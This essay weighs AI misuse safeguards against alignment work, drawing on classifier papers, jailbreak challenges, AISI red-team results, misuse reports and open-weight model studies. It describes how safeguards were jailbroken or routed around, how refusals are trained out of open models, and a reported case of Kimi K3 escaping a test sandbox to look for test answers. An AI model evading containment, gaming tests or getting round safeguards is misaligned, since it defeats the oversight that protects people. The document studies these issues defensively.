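People spent thousands of hours attacking a system that refused nearly half of its users' requests. The version with the low refusal rate had faced only automated attacks, so the paper did not show whether a usable system would withstand determined human attackers.

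### The public challenge

Anthropic put a protected version of Claude online from 3 to 10 February 2025 and invited anyone to try to break it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two.

Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, found the only jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. Valen Tagliabue was the first to pass all eight levels, and Andres Aldana also passed them all. Hunter Senft-Grupp found a borderline universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total.

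Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could fix weaknesses and investigate users who repeatedly triggered the filter. Both points seem right, but a state or a well-funded group could spend far longer than a week, and might care much more about success than someone competing for a $20,000 prize.

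The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic's earlier test had asked only for a universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps.

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because they worry mainly about novices, who need correct, detailed answers at many steps and can't tell a good answer from a bad one. The most successful participant in the first test got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of a full answer at each of ten steps, and needed all ten, the chance of success would be about 0.6%. This calculation simplifies the paper's own model, which also allows for partial answers, and assumes that success at each step is independent of the others. That assumption is false for a universal jailbreak, which makes it much more dangerous in a novice's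 hands.

Willison's objection has more force when the attacker is an expert, who may need help with only one or two steps.

### What Anthropic switched on in May 2025

Anthropic first used the classifiers as part of its AI Safety Level 3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. This level is for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make, obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was such a model but could not rule it out, so it applied the protections as a precaution, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It reserved the right to remove them if they proved unnecessary.

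At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. The experts Anthropic consulted thought the danger lay in help over a long period, with repeated questions, so Anthropic did not design the classifiers to block single facts that anyone can look up.

Anthropic also set up a second group of more powerful classifiers that read conversations afterwards. They are too slow to stop an answer, but Anthropic uses them to see what the first group missed and how many harmless requests it blocked. When somebody finds a new jailbreak, a model generates many similar examples and Anthropic retrains the classifiers on them, aiming to fix the weakness within days or weeks. Vetted customers are exempt from some of the blocking, but Anthropic can end an exemption if it finds signs of misuse.

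To protect the model's weights from theft by criminals and other non-state attackers, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems and required two people to authorise certain actions.

Each of these measures needs people to maintain it. A company can't develop a classifier and then move the whole team to alignment, because attackers will keep looking for new weaknesses.

### The 2026 version

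Further testing showed that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers, since an answer can look harmless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with one classifier that checks the question and the answer together. The single classifier was safer but cost 50% more to run.

Anthropic then reduced the compute required by adding a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious conversations to the better classifier. In the final system, this stage is a probe, which needs almost no extra compute because it reads internal activity that Claude produces anyway. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic.

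The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Added computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system with separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
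| One classifier for question and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe (final system) | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to compute use, compared with 23.7% for the version in the 2025 paper.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. None found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. But at the earlier system's rate of vulnerabilities, attackers would have found between three and four in 198,000 attempts on average. They would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The final system is probably better than the earlier one, but these numbers don't show whether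 it is better than the two systems in between.

Anthropic's claim that refusals fell by 87% also needs some care, because it compares 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, a figure that came from about 19 conversations. Compared with the earlier system in the table, refusals fell by about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more often than the two intermediate ones. Its rate of one refusal in 2,000 requests is still very low.

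Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, using substantial effort and automated tools. The programme had found none that answered every question, so one group of testers failing to find such a jailbreak doesn't mean that none exists.

### How long it takes AISI to break a safeguard

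AISI tests systems from several developers, so its results are a useful check on the companies' own tests. Its experts measure how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts broke the first in ten minutes using an already public attack. The second took them more than seven hours and required a new attack.

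AISI has nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

The British government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents the comparison as a roughly 40-fold improvement between generations of models. That is generous, because the comparison covers only two systems. AISI does not name them, so the change could partly reflect a difference between two companies. AISI also chose to compare them on biological misuse, which companies defend against more heavily than almost anything else.

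Progress elsewhere has been much slower. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Xander Davies (2025) described a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The latest models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and about five hours to break. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and attackers improve. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

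AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort companies put into them. In a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. Some people had expected more capable models to become hard to jailbreak on their own, because they would understand what the user was trying to do. AISI's conclusion may be its most useful finding for dividing up safety effort, because if it's right, a company that cuts its misuse team can't count on better models to make up the difference.

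### Misuse that has already happened

People are already using AI systems to cause harm. Besides the Russian espionage operation described earlier, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage by September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes how suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands ransoms, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In one theft from that operation, AI agents did nearly all the work. The report also describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group fired a guided rocket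 in a test that appears to have failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that it could use without Claude.

The five biological cases, all involving working scientists, are more ambiguous, but they show what a classifier can and can't do. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, work that could help someone give early warning of a pandemic or cause one. The classifiers blocked this kind of work on Anthropic's better models, so the researcher used two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic thinks those models provided mostly clerical help.

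In another case, the classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application to study more transmissible forms of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its products. The platform's developer then set it up to send a competitor's model any requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

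The classifier let two projects on toxins go ahead largely unimpeded, as Anthropic had intended. It was supposed to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and these projects involved experts studying new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. A third project, on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, also got through. Claude Opus 5 drafted its whole grant application in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, but Anthropic notes that the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it.

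Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably judge intent in such work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. This would shift much of the work of preventing misuse from people who train classifiers to people who vet users.

### How far this supports more misuse work

The case for emphasising misuse is that a company can see fairly clearly what its spending achieves. It can measure how often attacks succeed with and without a classifier, it knows what the classifier costs, and it can protect its users within the month. The work also addresses attackers who already exist rather than a danger that may never appear. Alignment teams usually can't show such definite results. No test yet shows how likely a model is to be hiding its aims, so it is much harder to tell whether a year of research made that less likely.

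It would be a mistake, however, to treat a lower attack rate as an equal reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

The 4.4% figure is a rate per attempt, and an attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 99%. But a biological attack takes more than one dangerous answer. It also needs someone who wants to carry it out, correct instructions, materials, laboratory skill and enough luck to avoid getting caught. The tests measure only one step in this process. AISI gives a similar warning about its own results, because a model that complies with a harmful request may give an answer that is wrong or that a novice can't use.

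The classifier's value therefore depends heavily on how many capable attackers would otherwise have used Claude, which nobody knows. Even a perfect classifier would prevent no attacks if there were no such attackers, but delaying just one by a few weeks could save many lives.

Comparable measurements are also rarer than Anthropic's papers might suggest. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that leading companies rarely tested models both with and without their protections, and that many published results were too vague to guide policy. Without the results for unprotected models, readers can't tell whether a model is safe because its safeguards work or because it was never able to do much harm. AISI's results fill part of this gap, but it doesn't name the systems, so customers can't use the results to choose a safer one.

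The cost has fallen, but it excludes the staff who review cases, fix weaknesses and vet customers. The average refusal rate also understates the burden on scientists. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than an ordinary classifier did. This burden may grow as models improve. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of biological research that could be used for good or harm, because the company could no longer be sure that the model was too weak to help an expert.

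Companies can use the classifiers now, and several have added similar protections. They probably gain time by doing so. AISI expects the cost of building a model with any given ability to keep falling, so dangerous abilities will eventually reach developers with weak safeguards or none. Good protection on the leading models can still delay this, giving governments time to prepare, for example by improving their defences against disease. This is a good reason to do the work, but the benefit depends on how others use the time.

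The documented cases support misuse work in general better than they support more work on classifiers for biological weapons. The clearest harm came from hackers and weapons engineers, while the most thoroughly tested classifiers are meant to stop novices from getting biological or chemical weapons. These classifiers may already have deterred some novices, which would leave little trace in a report on misuse. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and says their safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. That fits with the safeguards working, but attackers may also have hidden better.

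Real cases also give less reason than they once did to prioritise work on misuse over work on misalignment, because models have now broken into real systems without anyone asking them to.

The results support extending good safeguards to more topics and companies more strongly than they support perfecting the best ones. A biological classifier that adds 1% to compute and refuses one request in 2,000 can't improve much on either figure, although it could still become harder to break. Larger improvements are possible for a model that can be jailbroken in ten minutes on requests outside biology, or for a company whose safeguards last 30 minutes when a competitor's last five hours.

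## Open-weight models and the limits of company safeguards

Even a safeguard that takes experts hours to break protects only the copies of a model run by the model's developer. Classifiers work because every request passes through the developer's computers, and bans and user vetting work because every user needs an account. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can leave the classifier out, and nobody checks who they are.

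AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) adds that the loss is permanent. The developer of a closed model can fix a weakness or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

Trained refusals come with the weights, but extra training can undo them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, this is possible because safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attempts to prevent this failed within several hundred steps of extra training. Anyone with the right hardware can do that much training easily. An attacker may not need to do any, because people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

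In AISI's hacking tests, safeguards on open models barely hindered the testers. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers easily got past the refusals. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped develop attacks without any refusals, according to The Decoder.

Open weights also have benefits. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to an AI company, and some safety research, including part of AISI's, requires access to the weights.

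### How far behind open models are

In its study, AISI gave open and closed models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and looked for closed models whose scores matched those of the open models. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, so it was four months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

AISI also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. Based on these results, AISI puts the overall gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated attack than a closed model seven months older, so its gap on that test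 was more than seven months.

The narrowing is fairly weak evidence of a trend, because the 2026 figure rests on two open models. It also describes how quickly open developers caught up with closed models from late 2025 and early 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI does not claim to know how soon open models will match them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, released in July, was still well below the newest closed models. But TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts.

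Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) instead measured general ability, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind at release.

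In Raschka's figures, the gap does not narrow steadily. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, was 71 days behind at launch, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. The true gaps may be larger, since companies could have had equally good private models earlier.

Other estimates are mostly similar. Epoch AI puts the average gap in 2026 at four months on its index of general ability, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks the models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, which would make open models look closer to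 the frontier than they are.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during that training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

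Moonshot then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, giving the model three attempts to write a working attack on each flaw. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security material, 33.3% for Kimi K3, and 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

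The removal reduced the gain from the new training by only a sixth. Without it, the score would have risen by about 57 points. Somebody with similar data and enough computing power could probably restore the missing skill. Moonshot also removed material only from the later stages of training, so Kimi K3 presumably retained whatever it had already learned about hacking.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot aimed only to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open model. Its defence is that closed models that had been public for at least three months were still better at hacking. But companies guard those closed models with classifiers and bans, so Moonshot is treating a restricted ability as if everyone already had it. By the same standard, a developer could release an extremely dangerous open model as long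 as a closed one was slightly more dangerous.

### Keeping biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues removed dangerous material earlier, before training the model. They drew up a list of terms common in papers on risky biology. In the stricter version of their method, they discarded every document with two or more of those terms, 8% to 9% of the total. In the other version, a classifier checked some of the flagged documents, and they kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

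They then trained models from scratch on the filtered text and tested them on fairly harmless biology as a proxy for weapons knowledge. On one form of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of extra training on the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times what the best earlier methods could.

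O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 training steps is still not many, because someone able to run 100 can usually run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to get, and note that a research dataset on fairly harmless biology, with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it, and none of the defences withstood a combination of attacks.

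The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, have since gone further than filtering. Using medicine as a test case, they actively suppressed a model's medical knowledge while it learned everything else. Restoring that knowledge took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. But their model was even smaller, with one billion parameters.

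OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss, the open model it released in August 2025, is less encouraging. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. Once both models had been trained not to refuse, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as expected from its general ability. Halving the data therefore seems to have had little effect, perhaps because most facts still appeared in the remaining half.

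Wallace and colleagues also tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible by training it further in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing power. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but overall the model performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI did not consider highly dangerous in either field. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open model already did about as well on most biology tests.

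So OpenAI could justify this release mainly because the model wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous, and that argument gets weaker as models improve. Wallace and colleagues warn that many open releases could add up to a dangerous level of ability, even if each was only slightly better than the last.

Filtering is probably more promising for biology than for hacking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds that filtering can work for a whole field of science, but leaves open whether it works for harmful abilities closely tied to useful ones. Attacking software takes much the same skills as writing and repairing it, which may be why Moonshot's cut had so little effect.

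### The argument for moving effort to alignment

The narrow gap between open and closed models suggests an argument for spending less on safeguards:

1. A closed model's safeguards stop people from getting dangerous help from that model.
2. An equally capable open model appears within months.
3. Attackers can use the open model without classifiers, bans or vetting, and can remove its refusals.
4. The closed model's safeguards therefore only delay attackers by those few months.
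5. Alignment research is useful for longer, so companies should move staff and money to it.

AISI's findings support the second and third steps, at least for hacking. But AISI concludes that defenders have a short time to prepare, and does not suggest that companies should cut their safeguards.

The fourth step also understates the value of the delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new AI ability would lead to two serious attacks a month, that safeguards stop 90% of them, and that an open model catches up after five months. The safeguards prevent nine attacks before they become useless for that ability. If the next closed model brings another dangerous ability, its safeguards prevent nine more. As long as closed models keep improving, attackers stay five months behind legitimate users of the best models.

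Attackers also don't always switch to open models when they could. The Russian-speaking espionage operator and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates both used Claude in 2026, when good open models were already available. They may have found Claude more capable or just more convenient, and either way a ban would have made their work at least somewhat harder.

### What defenders can do with a few months

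The delay is most useful when defenders can act quickly. A software company with access to the best closed model can search its own code for flaws and fix them before attackers have an equally good open model. A few months may be enough, but only if the fixes reach users promptly. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the open model GLM 5.3 had turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

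Defences against biological attacks usually take much longer to build. A vaccine or a system to detect new diseases can take years to develop, so a delay of four to seven months would help less, even though companies' safeguards are usually strongest in biology. AISI's figures cover only hacking, and the gap in biology may be different.

### How much the most capable models matter

Some attacks may be possible only with the best models, and companies still control access to those. Open models that are only a few months behind closed ones can also be much less capable when closed models are improving quickly, as Kimi K3's hacking results showed in July 2026.

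But a criminal often doesn't need the best model. Once an open model is good enough to help with a certain kind of extortion, safeguards on better models do little to prevent that crime. The open model may also be cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Safeguards therefore do the most good when they cover abilities that no open model has yet. A company could regularly test the leading open models and put less effort into blocking help that people can already get from them. This would be a reason to move staff to other safeguards before moving them to alignment.

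### Making open models safer

If filtering works on large models, the third step of the argument is partly wrong for biology, because an attacker could remove a model's refusals and the model would still lack the knowledge to help. Filtering also seems to have fairly small drawbacks. O'Brien and colleagues needed very little extra computing power for it, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test even after Moonshot's filtering.

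Filtering training data is a way to prevent misuse, so its success would support moving effort from classifiers to training data rather than to alignment. Most closed developers already use basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), so they have some experience to share.

The main difficulty is that every developer of a strong open model would have to filter its data, because attackers can choose a model whose developer didn't. Some developers seem less careful than others. GLM-5.2 was far behind the best closed models in safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

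### Misaligned open models

The last step of the argument assumes that alignment research stays useful after open models catch up, but open models can be misaligned too. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in the UK through a configuration flaw and reached the internet. Constantin reports that the model was looking for the answers to a test. The escape caused no direct harm, but if a more dangerous fault appeared in an open model, the developer could not correct the copies people had already downloaded.

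A closed company's alignment work, like its safeguards, directly protects only its own models. Other developers would have to adopt the methods to protect theirs, and data filtering is unlikely to substitute for alignment work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower kinds of behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs precise facts to help with a weapon but no special knowledge to behave badly.

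Criminals have a good reason to remove an open model's refusals, but hardly anyone wants an agent that ignores its user's instructions. People who download a well-aligned model will therefore usually try to keep it aligned, although they could damage its alignment by accident. O'Brien and colleagues found that even harmless extra training could undo some safeguards that developers add late in training.

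This is probably the best reason to think that alignment research would stay useful after a company loses its lead over open models. But it also makes the trade-off that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe more serious, because classifiers and account bans can't stop a criminal from using an obedient open model. If companies share better alignment methods with open developers, it becomes more important for those developers to also keep dangerous knowledge out of their models.

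## The 2025 dispute over an Anthropic safeguards job advertisement

In 2025 Dave Orr, who had recently left Google DeepMind to lead Anthropic's Safeguards team, advertised for machine learning experts in a post titled *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* on a forum popular with AI safety researchers. One commenter objected that most people who could do this work "could do something even better, such as averting risks from misalignment".

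The short exchange that followed contains many of the main arguments about how to divide safety effort. It was about where one more person should work, a narrower question than how a company should divide its whole staff.

### The critic and the replies

The critic thought misuse was the smaller danger and much closer to a solution that needs few resources. Safeguards on a company's own service address only a small part of misuse, because people can use stolen models or open-weight ones, which the critic put 6 to 12 months behind the best closed models. AISI later estimated a shorter gap for hacking, which slightly strengthens this point. Also, most misuse through company services would involve other companies' models. Better safeguards at Anthropic probably wouldn't protect those, while alignment research might improve safety at several companies.

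This advice applies best to people who could do either job equally well. Orr asked for a strong background in machine learning but did not require experience in safety, so some applicants might otherwise have taken ordinary AI jobs.

Orr agreed that alignment was extremely important, but argued that good safeguards at Anthropic could start a race to the top, in which other companies try to match them. Anthropic's actions had influenced Orr's own work at Google DeepMind. When a reader asked whether Anthropic would keep publishing its safeguards research so that other companies could use it, Orr said it planned to. Anthropic has since published at least one such paper, the January 2026 paper on its improved classifiers.

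*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) provides some evidence for a race to the top. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each said that their best models might give dangerous help with biology and that they had added safeguards. Anthropic was first, but the companies' models were becoming more capable at about the same time, so the others might have acted without its example.

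The safeguards also varied a lot in quality. Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their safeguards worked, while Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing. xAI's model answered direct requests about making sarin, a nerve gas, although xAI may have meant its filters to be narrow. Getting other companies to adopt safeguards seems easier than getting them to adopt good ones.

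Another commenter thought the main reason to work on safeguards was that the work could also help prevent misalignment. Its methods might carry over, and so might the policies and political support it helps to create. The commenter thought someone who chose safeguards projects with this in mind could reasonably expect to help about as much with misalignment as they would on Anthropic's alignment science team. But the commenter mostly agreed with the critic about the typical applicant, and advised most people worried about misalignment to join the alignment team unless they were unusually well suited to safeguards or had found an especially promising project there.

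### The same argument in 2023

Aidan O'Gara had started a similar discussion in December 2023 with *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse*. O'Gara argued that research on adversarial robustness (resistance to jailbreaks and similar attacks) was worth doing because misuse could lead to catastrophe and models still gave harmful help when attacked.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI control nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that a company could prevent most catastrophic misuse without more robust models. His reply became Redwood's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. For biology, Greenblatt would remove the dangerous subjects from the main model's training data and offer them only through a separate service. Users would have to prove their identity and pay perhaps five times the normal price. Several different AI monitors would check their requests,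 and people would review the most suspicious ones. The company would cut off anyone caught seeking a weapon and report them to the FBI.

The monitors could be fairly unreliable and still work. If a terrorist needs 100 answers and the monitors catch each request only 5% of the time, the chance of catching at least one is 99.4%, and one is enough for a ban.

A universal jailbreak that also evaded every monitor would invalidate this calculation. Greenblatt hoped that bans would come too quickly for anyone to find one by trial and error. AISI has broken every system it has tested, which makes this hope seem somewhat optimistic, although its testers presumably faced no risk of arrest.

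The plan would also be weaker against many attackers. If 200 people tried, the chance that at least one got through would be about 70%. Greenblatt proposed shutting the service down, or spending much more on human review, once the FBI had more than three open investigations.

Hacking is different, because many thousands of people already do it for pay and AI mostly makes their work cheaper. Greenblatt guessed that a company could miss up to 100,000 hacking requests and still keep the damage below $100 million, assuming that models were not far better than human hackers. That assumption is less safe in 2026.

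O'Gara answered that better robustness would save money even if Greenblatt's plan worked, because unreliable monitors would leave people more to read. O'Gara estimated that having people read every message from a ChatGPT subscriber would cost at least $6.25 of the $20 monthly fee.

Greenblatt also doubted that preventing misuse through company services was the best choice for most people who wanted to do good. Hacking or propaganda on a catastrophic scale would take so many requests that society would notice early and could restrict access to the models. Bioterrorism would take fewer requests, but a terrorist would still need to succeed in a laboratory, and few competent people want to kill on that scale. Greenblatt acknowledged that many people who knew more biology were more worried.

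O'Gara replied that if catastrophes are hard to cause, people should also worry less about misaligned AI causing one suddenly. Greenblatt agreed only in part, arguing that a criminal has to get dangerous help without being noticed and then solve whatever problems the AI can't, while an escaped AI could supply the skill and persistence itself. It might spend six months earning money, recruiting followers and building a laboratory. Even if people noticed, they might be unable to find the computers it was running on, whereas a company can cut off a criminal's access.

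The two disagreed less about how to divide research. O'Gara had never claimed that robustness was the best choice for any particular person to work on, and wouldn't give it more than 5% or 10% of the research by people focused on AI safety. But O'Gara expected the field to reach 10,000 people later in the decade and thought its favourite subjects, such as interpretability, could not absorb them all, which would leave some people free to work on robustness. Greenblatt agreed with nearly all of this.

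By one measure, companies had already passed O'Gara's limit, since robustness made up an eighth of the safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted. But O'Gara meant the limit to apply to the whole field, and only to research, so it is of little use in deciding how many people a company should employ to review accounts.

### Security against theft

Stein-Perlman made much the same argument as the critic of Orr's post, and added that companies could stop offering their models widely if misuse became serious enough. This last point is more convincing for hacking than for biology, because the first clear sign of a biological attack might be an outbreak.

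Stein-Perlman and Greenblatt both argued against more work on misuse through a company's own services, but they thought it very useful to stop people from stealing model weights, which also helps prevent misuse. Stein-Perlman considered theft a much larger problem than misuse through company services, and thought companies were far less prepared for it.

One reason is that if a state could steal an AI system that greatly speeds up AI research, the developer would lose its lead and might feel unable to slow down for safety. Of the four companies, only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its models against states, and Stein-Perlman doubted it would do so in time. In May 2025, just before Anthropic had to meet its existing security standard, it had also changed the standard to exclude threats from some insiders. Hackers could exploit this gap by breaking into an employee's account.

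So the critics' advice is compatible with a large budget for preventing misuse, as long as much of it goes to security. It is mainly a reason not to add people to the teams that build classifiers.

### A sum with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose a company can add one team to either safeguards or alignment. Suppose also that the risk of a catastrophe from misuse is 2%, and that 40% of that risk comes through AI companies' own services. If a new safeguards team would remove 5% of the risk from those services, it would lower the total risk by 0.04 percentage points (2% × 40% × 5%).

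The risk from misalignment is 10%, and a new alignment team would remove 0.5% of it, or 0.05 percentage points. The alignment team would do slightly more good, although it would remove a much smaller share of the risk it works on.

Transfer can reverse this result. If the safeguards team also achieves 30% of what the alignment team would, it gains another 0.015 points and comes out ahead. The table shows the results when other numbers change as well.

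| Assumptions | Safeguards team (points) | Alignment team (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers, no transfer | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 30% transfer | 0.055 | 0.05 |
| 30% transfer, but only 20% of misuse risk comes through company services | 0.035 | 0.05 |
| 30% transfer, but the team protects only a quarter of company services | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 30% transfer, and misalignment risk is 30% | 0.085 | 0.15 |

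With the starting numbers, safeguards work is the better choice if transfer is above 20%. If only 20% of misuse risk comes through company services, transfer has to be above 60%.

Whether the second row or the fourth applies depends on Orr's argument about influence. The starting numbers are based on the assumption that the team's methods spread to every company. If Anthropic's models account for a quarter of the risk and no other company copies its safeguards, the direct benefit falls from 0.04 to 0.01.

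The commenter who stressed transfer thought it could be roughly complete for someone who aimed for it, which would give the safeguards team 0.09 points, well ahead of alignment. Greenblatt's published view was that the monitoring and human review he proposed would transfer well to AI control, but that the solutions to misuse and misalignment would mostly be separate in practice. If so, transfer is high for some safeguards projects and low for most of the rest, and the choice of project could matter more than the choice of team.

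The shares of risk that each team removes are the hardest numbers to defend. If the alignment team removed 0.25% of its risk instead of 0.5%, its benefit would be 0.025 points, which is less than the safeguards team's benefit even without any transfer.

The calculation also applies only to the next team. A company without classifiers could greatly reduce misuse by hiring a few people to build them, but its hundredth safeguards engineer would probably add much less. The same is true of alignment, so the better choice can change as either team grows. Someone could agree with Orr's critic about the next hire and still want Anthropic to keep a large Safeguards team.

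### Whether companies would do the work anyway

Greenblatt also pointed out in 2023 that serious harm from misuse would be a huge threat to an AI company's business. A company that wants to stay powerful therefore has its own reasons to invest heavily in preventing such harm. If so, someone who wants to do the most good should perhaps leave this work to people who would do it for the salary.

If half of the safeguards team's direct benefit would have happened anyway, because the company would have hired other people, the direct benefit falls from 0.04 to 0.02 points. Even with 30% transfer, the total is only 0.035 points, so alignment work again has the larger benefit.

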